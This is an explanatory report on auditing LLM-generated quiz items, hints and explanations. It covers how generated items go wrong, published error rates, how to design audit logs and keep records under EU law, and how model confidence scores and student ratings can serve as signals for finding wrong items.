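# Model Confidence and Student Feedback as Signals for Auditing LLM-Generated Educational Content

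## What an audit of generated teaching material has to find out

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can write a quiz question in seconds, along with a hint, an explanation and an answer key, which is the answer the system treats as correct when marking. Testing specialists call a single question an item. Here the word also covers hints, explanations and any other piece of teaching material that can be right or wrong on its own.

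Models produce items much faster than teachers can read them. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2025) reports that 34 physics students at ETH Zurich, each working with a problem-writing chatbot for an hour and a half, together generated 543 practice problems. The problems went through only basic checks before the students saw them. An audit checks such content after generation to find out how much of it is wrong and which items are at fault. The dependable method is for a subject expert to read every item and record a verdict, called the expert label. Where that is too much work, auditors look for signals in records that the platform may already keep. These include confidence scores, which are numbers meant to show how likely a model's output is to be correct, as well as students' ratings and answers. How much these signals can help depends first on what counts as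 wrong.

### How an item can fail

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from Drexel University, where instructors asked a model for questions on NumPy, the Python library for working with grids of numbers. One question showed a three-by-three grid holding the numbers 1 to 9 and asked what remains after slicing it with `-3:` for the rows and `:-1` for the columns. Negative numbers count from the end, so `-3:` keeps the last three rows, which here means all of them, and `:-1` keeps every column except the last. The answer is a grid with the rows 1 2, 4 5 and 7 8. Three of the four options left out a row, and the fourth had the right rows in reverse order, so even a student who understood slicing had no correct option to choose.

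A generated question can be unsolvable because it omits something the student needs, such as a quantity in a physics problem, or because it assumes an event that never happened. *From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert review of reading questions for Portuguese primary schools. One question asked why a mother became angry with her eldest daughter, although she does not become angry with her in the story.

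A question has a wrong key when the right answer is among the options but the system credits another one. A faculty reviewer in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* described one question's answer as "totally incorrect as initially written". Another reviewer objected that two choices were potentially correct. This is a separate fault, because the keyed answer may be defensible but so is an option marked wrong. A question from An and colleagues about the cost function for logistic regression had this second fault. It offered both "log likelihood" and "cross-entropy", which are the same quantity apart from sign and scaling.

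An explanation can be false even when the answer key is right. Geisler and Kortemeyer show a problem from GPT-5.2 Thinking about a toy car on a loop-the-loop. Its first three parts are sound. An optional last part adds friction and suggests approximating the force between track and car as *mg* + *mv*²/*R* all the way round. That formula holds at the bottom of the loop, but at the top, gravity helps keep the car on its circle, so the force is *mv*²/*R* − *mg*. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) worry most about fluent but wrong explanations like this, because a beginner has no reason to doubt them. They are less worried about errors that mostly annoy, such as feedback rejecting an answer of 0.3021 euros because the model solution had "30 cents".

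Last, an item may be correct but at the wrong level. An and colleagues rejected a question asking which property returns the shape of a NumPy array, with "shape" among the options. Even a good confidence score for the key would not expose this fault, because the key is right. An auditor has to decide beforehand whether such an item counts as wrong, and the published figures show how much this decision matters.

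### How often generated content is wrong

Those figures range from 0.1% to about two thirds. The models differ, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) gives the broadest picture of ordinary use. It analyses 900 conversations that students and other users held with 35 chatbots configured by college teachers for their own purposes. Of these conversations, 91 (10.1%) contained incorrect content. Most of the chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers exported the data, and a few on GPT-5.4, but the conversations go back to February 2025 and the earlier ones presumably ran on older models. The study counts a conversation once whether it contains one false sentence or a dozen, so the error rate per message is probably lower.

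A model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labeled the failures in the conversations. On 45 conversations that two researchers had also coded, its labels agreed closely with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But that figure pools 29 types of failure. At a rate of 10%, only four or five of the 45 conversations would have contained incorrect content, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model identifies factual errors. Factual errors were also far less common than skipped steps. In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required, which can spoil a lesson even if everything the chatbot says is true.

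Herklotz and colleagues read all 2,389 feedback texts that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich in January 2024 and found at least one error in 167 of them (7.0%), even though the platform had sent GPT-4 the instructors' solutions with every task. They counted as errors even wording that might merely confuse a first-semester student. Feedback on wrong student answers contained an error about 11% of the time, against less than 3% for right ones, so the students most in need of an explanation got the least reliable ones. Two of the 38 tasks accounted for more than 60 of the 167 faulty texts, but about two thirds of the tasks produced at least one, so the error rate is much higher when counted by task than by text.

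In July 2025, An and colleagues reported that about two thirds of their generated questions "did not meet our objectives." This is an instructor's rule of thumb, based on typically having to generate at least fifteen questions, mainly with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, to get five good ones for each break in a lecture. The rejects included trivial questions and questions whose longest option gave the answer away. Other reviewers have rejected fewer questions, either because they were less strict or because their drafts were better. The expert panel in *Can students identify AI?*, a study of medical questions at Saarland University, rejected 18.2% of the questions first generated. Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, found 89% of their system's physics questions fully specified and directly usable.

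A question can have a correct answer key and still not be usable. *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2026) assessed correctness and usability separately. In March 2026, five models each wrote 60 questions about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 produced no wrong answer keys, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced two, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Doubao produced five each. Specialists rated only 52 of the GPT-5.4 questions and 54 of the Gemini 3 questions directly usable. Finding no wrong keys in 60 questions is also compatible with a true rate of wrong keys as high as 6%.

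*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in UK secondary schools in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. The tutors changed 25.6% of the 3,617 messages it drafted, mostly to adjust the pace or tone, and found five factual errors (0.1%), the widest gap between two counts of the same material. They looked for errors only among the messages they had edited, so the count would omit any that a tutor missed the first time.

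The measured failure rate also depends on who judges. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 97.8% of 9,074 generated English questions for American schools passed a commercial automated evaluator. When models from three other vendors judged a sample, their verdicts agreed with the evaluator's only a little better than chance (a kappa of about 0.13), and they agreed with one another no better. The 2.2% failure rate is therefore specific to that evaluator and may be far from the rate a panel of teachers would find.

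These numbers mean little without a comparison, because human authors make mistakes too. In the Portuguese study by Leite and colleagues, 33 of 45 human-written questions passed the expert review, as did 33 of 45 from GPT-4o and 33 of 45 from Gemma-2. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of an existing high-school statistics exam. The evidence is also dated. Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on questions for health students in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*. They found 15 studies, ten of which used ChatGPT 3.5, and rated the certainty of the comparisons with human authors very low. A platform running a model from late 2026 therefore has to measure its own error rate rather than take one from that literature.

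### The share and the list

An auditor needs to estimate what share of the content is wrong and identify which items are wrong. The estimate helps a school decide whether to use the material, or whether to change the model or the instructions that produce it. A teacher needs the list of wrong items to repair a quiz before the next class. A signal that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for the other.

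Estimating the share of wrong items depends on calibration, the match between confidence scores and how often items are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. An auditor could then average the scores, and a mean of 0.95 would imply that about 5% of the items are wrong. Compiling a list of the wrong items depends on whether they score lower than correct ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

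Confidence scores can do well on calibration and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse, as two invented question banks show. Each has 5% of its items wrong. In the first, the model gives every item a confidence of 0.95. Calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help the auditor find the wrong items. In the second, every wrong item scores 0.97 and every correct item 0.99. The AUROC is 1, and sorting by score puts all the wrong items at the bottom, but the average score is about 0.99, which suggests that only 1% of the bank is wrong. Real scores fall between these extremes, depending partly on how the system computes them. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of automated checks, Moore and Diana (2026) caution against assuming that a model's confidence is calibrated.

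### A thousand items, fifty of them wrong

An auditor sets a threshold on a signal and flags every item on the wrong side of it. How useful the flags are depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are wrong. Suppose a platform holds 1,000 items and 50 are wrong, a base rate of 5%. A signal flags 60% of the wrong items and 10% of the good ones.

| | Wrong items | Good items | Total |
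|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong items that the signal flags, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, here 30 out of 125, or 24%. The other 95 flagged items are false alarms. The signal flags only a tenth of the good items, but there are 19 good items for every wrong one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags.

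Such a signal still helps an expert find errors. The 125 flagged items include 30 wrong ones, whereas 125 items picked at random would include about six. But the proportion of items flagged is a bad estimate of the proportion that are wrong, because at 12.5% it is two and a half times the true error rate.

AUROC does not show how many of the flags will be false. Treated as a two-level score, with ties counting half, this signal has an AUROC of 0.75 whatever the base rate, but its precision changes greatly. In a bank of 1,000 items with 200 wrong, the signal would produce 120 true flags and 80 false ones, a precision of 60%. With ten wrong items, it would produce six true flags and 99 false ones, a precision of about 6%.

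Something similar happens with a signal that researchers have tried. In a clinical pharmacology study that Moore and Diana review, a question was flagged when two models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Recall was 35.3% and precision 54.6%, with false alarms on 7.1% of the sound questions. Those rates imply that about a fifth of the 87 cases were defective. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would drop to about 21% in a bank where 5% of the items are wrong.

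Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when faults are rare. The signal in the worked example is right on 885 of 1,000 items, or 88.5%, but a signal that never flagged anything would be right on 95%. Moore and Diana find the same problem in the results for SAQUET, a tool that checks multiple-choice questions for 19 kinds of writing flaw. SAQUET was 94.13% accurate over 5,149 decisions, but answering "no flaw" every time would have been 93.09% accurate.

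Recall can be calculated in the worked example only because its author decided in advance that 50 items were wrong. On a real platform, nobody knows that number. An expert who read only the flagged items in the example would miss the 20 wrong ones among the other 875. Moore and Diana therefore recommend that experts also review unflagged items to estimate how many problems were not flagged.

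## What the audit log records and what it leaves out

An auditor who wants to sample the unflagged items needs a complete list of items. That list comes from the audit log, the platform's stored record of how it made, showed, marked and changed each item. The platform has to record most of this as it happens, because a term later nobody can work out which settings a model ran with or when a student first saw a question.

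### One item from prompt to student

In this invented example, a teacher asks a platform for a physics practice question. The model writes, "A trolley starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds. How far does it travel?" The distance is half the acceleration times the square of the time, or 24 metres. The answer key wrongly gives 12 metres, perhaps because the distance was confused with the trolley's final speed, which is 12 metres per second.

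| Time (UTC) | Event | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2026, 09:14:05 | Question written | Item T-207, version 1; question text; model "example-model-2026-10-01"; full prompt; source passage (textbook, chapter 2, section 4); temperature 0.7 |
| 2 Nov, 09:14:41 | Key written | "12 m"; same model; separate prompt; temperature 0 |
| 2 Nov, 09:14:43 | Confidence score | 0.93; method: stated confidence; applies to the version 1 key |
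| 3 Nov, 10:02:10 | Display | Version 1, to student 58 |
| 3 Nov, 10:03:25 | Answer | Student 58: "24 m"; marked wrong |
| 3 Nov, 10:03:41 | Rating | Student 58: thumbs down |
| 4 Nov, 08:30:00 | Edit | Teacher 3 changes the key to "24 m"; item becomes version 2; no confidence score yet |
| 5 Nov, 11:20:32 | Display | Version 2, to student 71 |
| 5 Nov, 11:21:50 | Answer | Student 71: "24 m"; marked right |

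The log should record the exact model version because a provider can release a new version under the same general name. It should also record the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, so that others can repeat the generation under the same conditions.

The full prompt is everything the software sent to the model, usually far more than the user typed. Students using the ETH Zurich physics chatbot sometimes typed only "another one". Geisler and Kortemeyer describe how the software then used the earlier conversation and course materials to build the full prompt. A log with just the student's two words would not show whether an error came from the model or from a badly chosen source passage. The chatbot also offered several candidate problems at a time, and the researchers kept the ones that students passed over. Without those, an error rate would cover only the problems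 that students chose.

The log needs to record how each confidence score was produced, because the same number can mean different things under different methods. The 0.93 in the example is a stated confidence, a figure the model wrote when asked how sure it was. Another platform might compute a score from token probabilities, the probabilities the model gave to each word or word piece it produced. A third might use sampling agreement, the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer.

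A platform that uses a provider's model can record token probabilities only if the provider returns them with the text. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for some models, but generally not when a model reasoned at length before answering. Google offered them for several Gemini models, and Anthropic did not offer them for Claude. A platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read them directly. Because providers change these options from one model to the next, the log should show whether the platform requested probabilities and whether it received any. Without that record, an auditor cannot tell whether a missing score was lost or never existed.

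### What the timestamps are for

Suppose the platform learns in December that the model version it used in October often got motion problems wrong. If each log entry names the exact model version, the platform can use that name to find the affected items. If the log has only a general name, it can use the time of generation instead, provided that someone knows when the provider switched versions.

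The timestamps also show who saw an item before it was corrected. Student 58 gave the right answer on 3 November, and the platform marked it wrong. The teacher fixed the key the next morning, but the student may go on believing the wrong answer unless someone uses the log to find everyone who saw version 1 and tells them.

The order of events matters for interpreting a rating. Student 58 pressed thumbs down 16 seconds after being marked wrong, so the rating may be a response to the marking as much as to the question. In *Intrinsic and Contextual Factors Impacting Student Ratings of Automatically Generated Questions*, Johnson, Dittel and Van Campenhout tracked such sequences by grouping each student's actions on a question into a session, in time order. Their data came from VitalSource, a company that places generated practice questions beside its online textbooks. They dropped the 1.4% of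 sessions that lasted more than ten minutes, since those students might have left the textbook and come back. Response time, the gap between display and answer, may also include time away from the question. Student 58 took 75 seconds to answer, but the log does not record whether the student spent them thinking.

A tablet that was offline during a lesson may upload its events hours later, and its clock may be wrong. The log should therefore record both the time on the student's device and the time the server received each event.

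The question and its key need separate timestamps because the platform may not generate them together. In the later ETH Zurich sessions, the server generated the answer to a numerical problem only after a student had chosen it, which made the system faster. As a result, some of the problems that students did not choose had no key. An auditor who included these problems in the total would understate the share of keys that were wrong. Geisler and Kortemeyer avoided this by recording whether a solution existed for every problem.

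Recording separate times for the question and the answer key would also show whether the model version changed between the two, and which key was current when a student answered. Knowing the current key matters if a platform generates a new one each time someone opens a question, because two students could then give the same answer and get different marks.

### Gaps that spoil an audit

The most common signals are unusable if the log doesn't record how many times each question was displayed. Suppose two questions each get six thumbs down, but 40 students saw the first and 4,000 saw the second. The rates are 15% and 0.15%, yet a log that records only ratings makes the questions look equally bad. The right denominator depends on when the page lets students rate a question. VitalSource's students could rate a question after answering it, so Johnson and colleagues count each session as one opportunity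 to rate. On a platform that shows the rating buttons immediately, every display is an opportunity, even if the student never answers.

The log can also keep an old confidence score after an item is edited. The 0.93 in the example belongs to the key "12 m". If the platform carries it over to version 2, the log shows a correct item with high confidence, when the model was actually confident about a wrong one. Enough of these mistakes would make the confidence scores look better at separating correct items from incorrect ones than they are. The platform should attach each score to one version of an item and leave the field blank after an edit until it computes a new score.

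If the log records scores but not the method that produced them, an auditor could mistake a change of method for an improvement in the content. For example, if a platform switches methods in January, its average score might jump from 0.85 to 0.95 even though the content hasn't changed.

An audit log that loses deleted items can understate the model's error rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 50 wrong, suppose teachers delete 30 of the wrong ones after complaints and the log keeps no record of them. Of the 970 items left, 20 are wrong, or 2.1%. That figure is correct for what students now see, but the model's error rate was 5%. Automatic deletion can have the same effect. VitalSource's system removes questions that receive more than one thumbs down, which are the items an auditor would want to examine. A platform can hide an item from students and still keep its text, its history,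 and the date and reason for its removal.

Finally, someone may be able to alter the records. If the teacher's correction overwrote "12 m" with "24 m", the log would show that student 58 answered "24 m", that the key was "24 m", and that the answer was marked wrong. An auditor would suspect a fault in the marking software and never learn that the model had written a wrong key. The usual remedy is an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change old ones. It gives better protection if the people who produce the content don't also control the only copy.

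### Standards for the records

Platforms can take some of these fields from existing guidance. 1EdTech, a consortium of education companies and institutions that maintains technical standards, recommends in *AI-Generated Content Best Practices* (2025) that every piece of content carry a provenance record, a history of where it came from. The record should include the model and version, the prompts or parameters, the data sources, the date, people's role in checking the content, and later revisions. 1EdTech advises storing the record with the content and keeping an audit trail of what changed and who approved the result.

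One of its examples comes from ETS, the American testing organisation, which attaches three fields to generated questions that it stores in outside item banks. "Source" shows that the item came from AI, "Label" names the platform that produced it, and "SessionID" points to the whole conversation between the human author and the model that led to the first draft. "SessionID" is the most useful of the three to an auditor because it leads back to the prompt.

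1EdTech's guidance is voluntary and is mainly meant to let people see when AI helped to make something. It has no field for a confidence score or a student rating. It doesn't define a technical format, but it suggests places to put the information. Question & Test Interoperability (QTI), a format for moving questions between systems, has metadata fields that a platform can extend, so a provenance record can travel with the question. Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI), which lets students open an outside tool from their school's learning platform, does not transmit such metadata, so the tool's supplier may hold the whole history. 1EdTech notes that institutions can ask for ownership of the metadata when they buy a product.

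Recording what students do with an item requires a different kind of standard. Caliper Analytics, also from 1EdTech, records events such as a student answering a question, and the guidance suggests adding a field that marks the content as generated. The Experience API (xAPI) records similar events as short statements, such as "student 58 answered item T-207", with separate fields for when an event happened and when the server stored it. A sender can void a stored statement by issuing another but cannot rewrite it, which suits an audit well.

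Many software teams record calls to the model with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring programs. Its conventions for generative AI have fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and the amount of text processed. By default they leave out the text of prompts and replies, which may contain private information. To audit its content, a platform has to turn on recording of this text or save it elsewhere.

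None of these standards alone covers an item's path from prompt to rating. A platform that combines them needs to put the same item number and version number in every record. Without both, an auditor cannot connect a thumbs down to the prompt that produced the question.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the duty to keep logs depends on whether the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, including the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Four of these concern education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

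None of the logging duties applies to such systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, set the duties' start date at 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

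The EU AI Act's basic logging rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act prescribes specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It lists none for education, so a platform could probably comply without recording how often it displayed an item or how it computed a confidence score.

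Article 19, also on the Future of Life Institute's site, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, here the schools and other organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and data-protection law can override them. Six months is short for an audit, because a log from September could be deleted before the summer exams.

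Most practice questions probably fall outside the high-risk category, though the wording leaves some doubt. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". That wording could include a quiz that picks the next question based on the student's last answer. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the entry to evaluation that counts towards a grade, a qualification or academic standing, and exclude tutoring systems and adaptive practice that only support learning. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

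How a school uses the results can change a system's risk classification. The draft describes a learning assistant that gives students feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. It counts as high-risk because teachers also use the reports to help decide grades. A school that starts grading students with a tool sold for practice may take on the legal duties of a provider. The rule, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

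Under the draft, a tool that checks a teacher's exam for errors and ambiguous wording is exempt, because it improves work a person has already completed and leaves the final decision to the teacher. The exemption fits less well if another model wrote the exam. A company that relies on the exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system.

England's Department for Education has product safety standards for generative AI in schools, first published in January 2025 as "expectations". In them, the department asks suppliers to log prompts and responses, mainly so that schools can spot harmful content. Such logs would help an auditor trace a wrong answer, but the standards are guidance and do not specify the fields an accuracy audit needs.

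### How long to keep student records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep data about identifiable people only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Much of an audit log is not about students, so a platform can store the history of the content separately from the history of its use. Model versions, source passages and edits usually contain little personal information. 1EdTech reports that SameGoal, a company that makes software for schools, can store generated content for seven years or longer, and that ETS keeps generated assessment content indefinitely. Prompts need more care if students write them, because a student may mention a name or an illness while asking for help.

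Displays, answers and ratings are harder to keep. VitalSource stores them under an anonymous number and collects no student characteristics. Using a number reduces the harm from a leak, but under the GDPR the records are still personal data if the platform can link the number back to a student. After a set period, a platform could delete the individual events and keep totals for each version of an item, such as how many students saw it, chose each answer and gave each rating. Those totals are enough to compute most rates, but they don't show the order of events or how long each student took. They also don't show which students saw a wrong key, so the platform has to tell those students before it deletes the events.

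## How confidence scores are computed and what they measure

The model stated a confidence of 0.93 in its wrong answer key for the trolley question. A platform can instead use token probability, sampling agreement or a classifier trained on graded answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating these scores as interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or vice versa.

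### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The usual confidence score for an answer of *n* tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

*c* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If the model wrote the trolley's key as two tokens, "12" with a probability of 0.72 and "metres" with a probability of 0.98, the product would be 0.7056 and its square root 0.84. Taking the root makes answers of different lengths comparable. Without it, a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.95 for each token would score only 0.60 because it is longer.

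Averaging can also hide a low-probability token. If the model writes the same key as a ten-token sentence, and each of the other eight tokens has a probability of 0.99, the score rises to 0.96, even though the number 12 is no more certain than before.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how much the choice of tokens matters. They had the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a passage contains the answer. Each reply consisted of a short answer and an explanatory sentence in a fixed format. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when computed over the short answer alone. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when the rest of the reply was included, because about four fifths of the tokens were formatting and explanation. A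 platform that uses this score should therefore have the model write the answer key in a separate field so that software can find it.

The probability of a question's wording measures only how expected the words are, so it doesn't help check the answer key. Changing "trolley" to "wheelbarrow" would probably lower that probability, but the right answer would still be 24 metres. The reading question about the mother who never became angry used ordinary words. Only a score tied to the answer can help check the key, and even that score depends partly on phrasing. If the model could equally well have written "24 m", "24 metres" or "24.0 m", the probability is split between them, and a correct key may get a low score.

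*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that when a model reasons at length before answering, its answer tokens can have very high probabilities however poor the reasoning was. For example, if the model has already concluded in its reasoning that the distance is 12 metres, the token "12" is almost certain to follow in the answer.

The relationship between answer probability and correctness can even reverse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3, an open model, with its reasoning mode on and off, then fitted a formula to predict correctness from six signals. For the eight-billion-parameter version, a high answer probability counted in favour of correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. For the 32-billion version, it counted against correctness in both modes, though only slightly with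 reasoning off. An auditor can't assume that a higher probability means an answer is more likely to be correct without checking against expert labels.

Where token probabilities are available, they cost almost nothing to collect.

### Stated confidence

A platform can ask any model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 or as a label such as "fairly confident". This takes a few extra tokens if the model includes the rating with its answer, or another short call if the platform asks afterwards. The model generates the rating as text, so it depends on the wording of the request and on the model's tendencies.

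One of those habits is reusing a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values covered more than 78% of its answers. The model that Alves and Vermeersch tested used only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. A threshold cannot separate items that share a score, even if there are thousands of them.

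In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested how much a model's confidence signal depends on how it is requested. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a number, to give it as one of five labels, and to decide whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. If all three measured the same thing, they should have ranked the answers similarly. The rank correlations were only 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and decision, and −0.07 between number and decision. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the model passed when wrong answers were penalized.

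Larger models can do much better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence on general-knowledge questions had an AUROC of 0.92 for a DeepSeek model and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet. These figures are rough because they rest on only nine and eight wrong answers, respectively. Rewording the request for confidence moved the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, even though the answers stayed the same. A platform should therefore keep the wording fixed and log it with the score.

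A common variant, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "yes" or "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. It gives a finer scale than round numbers but again requires access to token probabilities.

### Sampling agreement

A platform can estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, instead of asking it how sure it is. Suppose the model answers the trolley question ten times, giving 24 metres seven times and 12 metres three times. The sampling agreement is the share of the most common answer, in this case 70%. The stored key is 12 metres, so only 30% of the replies match it, and this is the figure the auditor needs. If the audit logged only the 70%, the wrong key would seem fairly reliable.

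Confidence can be measured for any model by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree, but ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare, but with explanations, software first has to decide which replies mean the same thing. A platform can save money by stopping once the answers clearly agree. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), stopping early cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate.

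A model's repeated answers to a question can agree and still be wrong. Ding analysed repeated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check with Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. These questions are much harder than a school quiz, and a few may have incorrect answer keys, so the percentages don't apply to an ordinary question bank.

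Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. A platform that samples multiple-choice answers should shuffle the options between attempts, so that a preference for one position isn't counted as agreement about the content.

Althoubi's results are more favourable. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, agreement among eight samples from the smaller Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. But with reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five datasets and two model sizes. Reasoning still reduced the total number of errors, but the remaining errors were harder to spot from disagreement.

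### Classifiers trained on marked answers

The last method trains a classifier on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The classifier learns which answers tend to be wrong, then scores new ones. It can use the model's hidden state (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) or the text alone.

Alves and Vermeersch tried both. Their hidden-state classifier took the 2,304 numbers in the model's last layer at the end of the question and answer, and computed

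*c* = σ(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₂₃₀₄*z*₂₃₀₄ + *b*)

Each *z* is one of those numbers, rescaled to a common range, and each *w* is a weight learned from the marked answers. The constant *b* shifts the total, which the function σ converts to a score between 0 and 1. The AUROC was 0.88, the best of any method they tested. Their text classifiers, which used a separate small model to turn the passage, question and answer into numbers, reached 0.80.

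A hidden-state classifier needs a model whose internals the platform can read, which rules out most commercial services, while a text classifier works with any model. Extracting the data took six hours on one graphics processor, and fitting the hidden-state classifier took less than two minutes. Marked answers are harder to obtain. Training used about 75,000 answers, which software could mark because the dataset included reference answers. A platform that relies on a teacher to mark items may have only a few hundred.

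The classifier may also need new thresholds for new material. Alves and Vermeersch applied the hidden-state classifier, without retraining, to six other datasets, including TextbookQA, whose questions are about textbook passages. On TextbookQA, the scores still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but nearly all of them had dropped, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 79% of the correct answers.

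A classifier's accuracy can also be high largely because most of the answers it judges are correct. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used each model's internal state at the first token of the answer to predict whether answers from six open models were correct. The predictions were about 75% accurate. For Gemma 2 on general-knowledge questions, the classifier that used the hidden states directly was 78.5% accurate, but always predicting "correct" would have been 73.5% accurate.

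These classifiers may partly be learning which questions are hard. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B to predict its own success on exam-style questions and Qwen2.5 72B to predict Llama's success on them. Llama was 77.6% accurate and Qwen 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in judging its own answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states to predict when a model's repeated answers would disagree. In half of 24 comparisons, a simple classifier given only the question's words did at least as well as the hidden-state classifier at the layer where its signal first appeared. A score that reflects question difficulty could help an auditor find the topics with the most errors, but it would be weaker at finding one wrong answer key among easy questions.

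### Why none of the scores measures truth

Token probability and sampling agreement measure which answers the model tends to produce, stated confidence is itself model output, and a classifier compares a new answer with old ones. None of the four scores checks an answer directly, as calculating ½ × 3 × 4² checks the answer key for the trolley problem. They can track correctness only to the extent that the model's wrong answers differ from its right ones on these measures.

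Common misconceptions are a particular problem because a model that has learned one may repeat it with high confidence every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three further attempts supported the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. One of these errors was about the origin of the ambulance. A classifier could catch such an error only if something in the text or the hidden state resembled the errors it had learned from.

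### How a calibrated score can be useless

The Brier score is a common overall measure of confidence scores. For each item, it takes the difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. The average over all items is the Brier score, and lower is better. Grouping the items by score splits it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

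Suppose that group *k* contains a fraction *f*ₖ of the items and has score *c*ₖ, and that a share *a*ₖ of its items are correct. Let *a* be the share of all items that are correct.

- Reliability is the sum of *f*ₖ(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)². It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the sum of *f*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)². It is high when some groups contain many more wrong items than others, which is what an auditor needs.
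- Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*). It depends only on how many items are correct, not on the scores.

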